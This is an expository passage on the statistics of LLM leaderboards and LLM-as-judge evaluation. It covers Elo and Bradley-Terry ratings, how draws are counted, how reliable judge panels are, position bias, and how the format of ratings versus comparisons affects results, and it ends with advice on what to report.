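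Elo gives more weight to recent results. If two models start level at 1500 and each beats the other once, the winner of the second match finishes 3 points ahead. That makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but not for a fixed model. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) also points out that the rankings can depend on the settings, such as how far each result moves a rating. Chatbot Arena once used Elo, but its operator, Arena, now fits a Bradley-Terry model.

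Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, fit all the results at once, so their order no longer affects the ratings. They also estimate how closely each annotator's verdicts follow the overall ranking, and suggest warning or excluding annotators who score too low. In simulations with disruptive annotators, the method cut the inconsistency of the ratings to 30% of its level under ordinary Elo. On real data, though, it can't separate careless annotators from careful ones with unusual tastes.

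In November 2025 Arena's operator, then called LMArena, described a new way to show uncertainty. Each model gets a unique rank and a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank consistent with all the models' confidence intervals. If the top two models' intervals overlap and both lie entirely above the third's, the top two each have a spread of 1 to 2.

### What a draw means

Under Elo, a draw moves two ratings closer together, as if it were evidence that the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on about 160,000 comparisons from three Chatbot Arena datasets, covering text chat, search and images. Between 30% and 40% were draws. For each comparison in order, they used the current ratings to predict a win, loss or draw, then updated the ratings.

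Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved the accuracy of these predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help. The absolute gains were small. For Bradley-Terry ratings on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for queries rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Draws were only 4% to 11% less likely even in the 10% of comparisons where it was widest.

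Many draws may therefore mean only that the question was too easy to separate the models, as when both correctly name the capital of France. But difficulty had an effect only at the very bottom of the scale, so easy questions can't account for most draws.

The treatment of draws can change a rating gap considerably. Suppose X wins 30 comparisons with Y, loses 20 and draws 50.

| Treatment of draws | X's lead in Elo points |
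|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 35 |
| Ignored | 70 |
| Davidson's model, with its own tie parameter | 70 |

Suppose harder prompts reduce the draws to 10, and X wins 54 and loses 36. X still wins three decided comparisons for every two it loses, but counting draws as half-wins raises its lead from 35 points to 63. The other two methods keep it at 70. With half-win scoring, the gap therefore depends on how many easy questions users ask. Davidson's model accounts for draws through its tie parameter, so it can also predict how often the two models will tie.

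The separation is less complete on a full leaderboard, where all pairs usually share one tie parameter. A pair that draws more often than the rating model predicts will still get closer ratings. Tang and colleagues advise accounting for the properties of each query, which here would mean letting the expected share of draws vary with the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues use Davidson's model, but their judge can also call an answer "significantly better". They count that verdict as a full win, an ordinary "better" as 0.75 of a win and a tie as 0.5, which assumes that "better" lies halfway between a tie and "significantly better". On their leaderboard, the reference answer ranks fourth by rating but sixth by the share of comparisons won. The 16 win rates average 42% rather than 50%, which implies that about 16% of the comparisons were ties if every competitor played equally often.

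### Why more prompts cannot replace a second judge

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments to test how precisely LLM judges can measure differences between systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt configuration. In the main design, nine judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times per answer, using prompts from several benchmarks.

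The analysis splits each score into an overall average, separate effects for the system, the prompt and the judge, effects for their combinations, and random noise. If a judge is equally harsh on every system, the harshness cancels when two systems are compared, but a judge who consistently favours particular systems biases the comparison.

One judge might like concise answers and give model X an average of 3.6 and model Y 3.4, while another prefers thorough answers and gives X 3.3 and Y 3.5. Running the first judge on a thousand more prompts would measure its averages more precisely, but would not show that the second judge disagrees.

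Reliability, in this analysis, is the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from differences a new set of judges and prompts would reproduce. With n judges and unlimited prompts, it is:

S / (S + D/n)

With one judge, reliability can never exceed S/(S + D), where S is the variance between systems and D is the variance from judges' disagreements about particular systems. Using more prompts doesn't raise this ceiling. The table gives the ceiling for four sets of prompts. Anand chose the "screened" prompts because systems' scores differed widely on them.

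| Prompts | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Screened | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an older one and a duplicate of another judge. Removing these three cuts D on MT-Bench from two thirds of S to a quarter. With the six remaining judges, three of the four sets reach 0.8, the usual threshold for adequate reliability. The reliability of MT-Bench therefore depends on which judges are included.

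Anand recommends spending money on judges before prompts, but adding judges also has a limit, because some prompts consistently favour some systems. On MT-Bench, Anand's variance estimates imply that 30 prompts with unlimited judges would give a reliability of only about 0.82. Reaching 0.8 with 30 prompts would therefore take 25 judges, by the paper's calculation. With unlimited prompts, three judges would be enough to reach 0.8.

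Better grading instructions can help more than extra judges. Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for some questions. On matched data, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Anand also calculated the smallest gap between two systems' averages that is statistically distinguishable from zero. With one judge from the nine-judge panel, that gap on MT-Bench is 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale for 30 prompts and 0.54 for 80. The same formula gives about 0.47 for unlimited prompts.

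For comparison, Anand collected improvements reported in published papers. The 17 improvements on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17 points after conversion to the same scale, and all were below the threshold for 80 prompts. Across 60 improvements on various benchmarks, the median was 0.28 points, and 60% to 73% fell below the thresholds for established benchmarks. Anand treats this range as an upper bound because most of those papers used other instruments.

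An improvement below the threshold may still be real. The threshold counts the choice of judge as a source of error, which is right for a claim that one model is better in general, but too strict for a claim that GPT-4 scores it higher. The threshold would presumably be lower with current judges, since they disagree less.

Asking for comparisons greatly reduced the disagreement between judges. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems against GPT-4o-mini on 24 prompts, in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), or to between 0.954 and 0.974 without the systems from 2023. Anand emphasizes the contrast with ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798 for scoring, but that range leaves out the six-judge figures of 0.918 and 0.929, which are much closer to the ceilings for comparisons.

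Even with a ceiling of 0.986, one judge may be unable to separate close competitors. The systems' win rates against GPT-4o-mini ranged from 10% to 87%, and judges can easily agree on differences that large. For two similar systems, the smallest detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points with 30 prompts and 9.8 with 805, the size of AlpacaEval 2.

Anand found 53 published win-rate improvements, with a median of 7.0 points. Of these, 70% were below the threshold for one judge and 51% were below the threshold for two. Anand attributes this to the small number of prompts, but under the paper's formula, the threshold for one judge is about 9 points even with unlimited prompts, so adding a second judge would help more than adding prompts.

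Comparisons also introduce position bias. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when the judge saw its answer first than when the judge saw it second. A new model that always appears first would gain about 4.3 points compared with its average win rate across both orders. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds position bias mostly in close pairs, which decide the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

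### Reliable judges can be wrong together

Reliability measures whether another panel would reach the same result, not whether the result is right. If every judge favours long answers, their shared preference counts as a real difference between systems and raises reliability. In Anand's study, length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. Tripathi and colleagues found that judges that compare answers can be especially sensitive to style, so part of these judges' near-perfect agreement may reflect a shared preference for certain styles.

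Anand tested this on SummEval, a set of article summaries that experts had rated. Moving from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. But the share of system pairs that the judges and experts ranked in the same order rose only from about 80% to 86%. Whatever the size of the panel, the judges identified 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19% for guessing.

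Pairwise winners can reflect real differences in quality even when average scores are tied. In Yagubyan's experiment, judges picked winners although the average scores of the first and second answers did not differ significantly. That test pooled all 29 tasks, so the averages could match even if the first answer was clearly better on half of them and clearly worse on the rest.

### Training and evaluating in the same format

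An evaluation's format can also favour the method that produced a model. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported an early example in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately compare the same answers in pairs. They trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 new answers to each of 553 instructions.

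Human annotators judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two answers or by rating each one. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate compared with choosing at random from the 64 answers.

| Reward model | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
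| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The model trained on comparisons did about twice as well as the other model when people compared answers, but lost its lead when they rated them. The 0.7-point difference in the ratings results is well within the sampling error for 553 instructions, so the model didn't clearly fall behind. Even its 5.9-point lead in the comparison results is only about two standard errors. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the evaluator, and in a version of the experiment that fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers.

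Bansal and colleagues trace this to a conflict between ratings and direct comparisons. When they converted people's ratings into preferences, 59% disagreed with the direct comparisons. Most of these disagreements were mild: in 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs.

Some disagreement would arise even if people used the same format twice. If a tie paired with a winner counts as half agreement, ratings and comparisons agreed 63% of the time, and one annotator's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. The disagreement between formats may therefore be mostly ordinary noise, although some annotators' explanations suggested that they applied different standards when rating and comparing.

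Later studies confirm that the format affects rankings, but they don't repeat this design of training and evaluating in both formats. Zhong and colleagues had models' hypotheses both compared with each other and scored from 1 to 5. The two methods put 76% to 91% of pairs in the same order, depending on the subject. In the scientific subjects, at least 95% of the scores were 4 or higher, which left little room to distinguish the models.

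The claim that the scores are 430 to 725 times more compressed than the ratings has no real meaning, because the ratio divides Elo points by rubric points. Multiplying every rating by 10 would make it ten times as large. The important comparison is between the gaps in each measure and that measure's error.

The judge's ranking closely matched one from human experts, but the experts also compared answers, so the match doesn't show that comparisons are better than ratings. In *GenArena*, ratings from pairwise verdicts had a correlation of 0.86 with a human leaderboard for image editing, while pointwise scores had a correlation of 0.36, but that leaderboard was also based on comparisons, and the pointwise scores came from an earlier paper. In *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks judges instead of the models they evaluate, the two formats agreed on the order of 83% of pairs.

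The HelpSteer2 experiments had a similar gap. On AlpacaEval 2.0, policies trained on direct comparisons beat those trained on pairs derived from ratings, but that benchmark also uses comparisons. A convincing replication would use both formats for training and evaluation, and also measure an outcome that depends on neither, such as whether users complete their tasks.

### What to publish with a result

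The rule for ties can decide whether separate scoring or direct comparison looks more accurate. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can recognize appropriate use of what a chatbot knows about its user. When five judges scored responses separately, they gave the better one a higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the same score in 35.9% and a lower score in about 1%. Their accuracy is 63% if ties count as errors, 81% if they count as half right and 98% if they are dropped. Direct comparisons were right 89.0% of the time, which is better than separate scoring under the first two rules and worse under the third.

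A report that avoids this ambiguity might read: "In direct comparisons on 500 prompts, X beat Y on 45%, lost on 30% and tied on 25%. We showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. With ties counted as half-wins, X's win rate was 57.5%, plus or minus 3.7 points." The report should also give the judge's exact version and the source of the prompts. Readers who prefer to ignore ties can calculate that X won 60% of the decided comparisons.

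The margin of 3.7 points reflects only uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so the evaluator should repeat the test with at least one other judge. A leaderboard should also list the opponents and how often each pair met. To claim that X is good enough to use, the evaluator also needs to report the share of its answers that meet a stated standard.

Few papers include this much. Anand's audit of 227 papers that used an LLM judge to compare systems found that 70% gave the number of prompts or other test items and 46% reported any uncertainty. Only 16% controlled the order of the answers, though order matters only in papers where the judge compared answers with each other.
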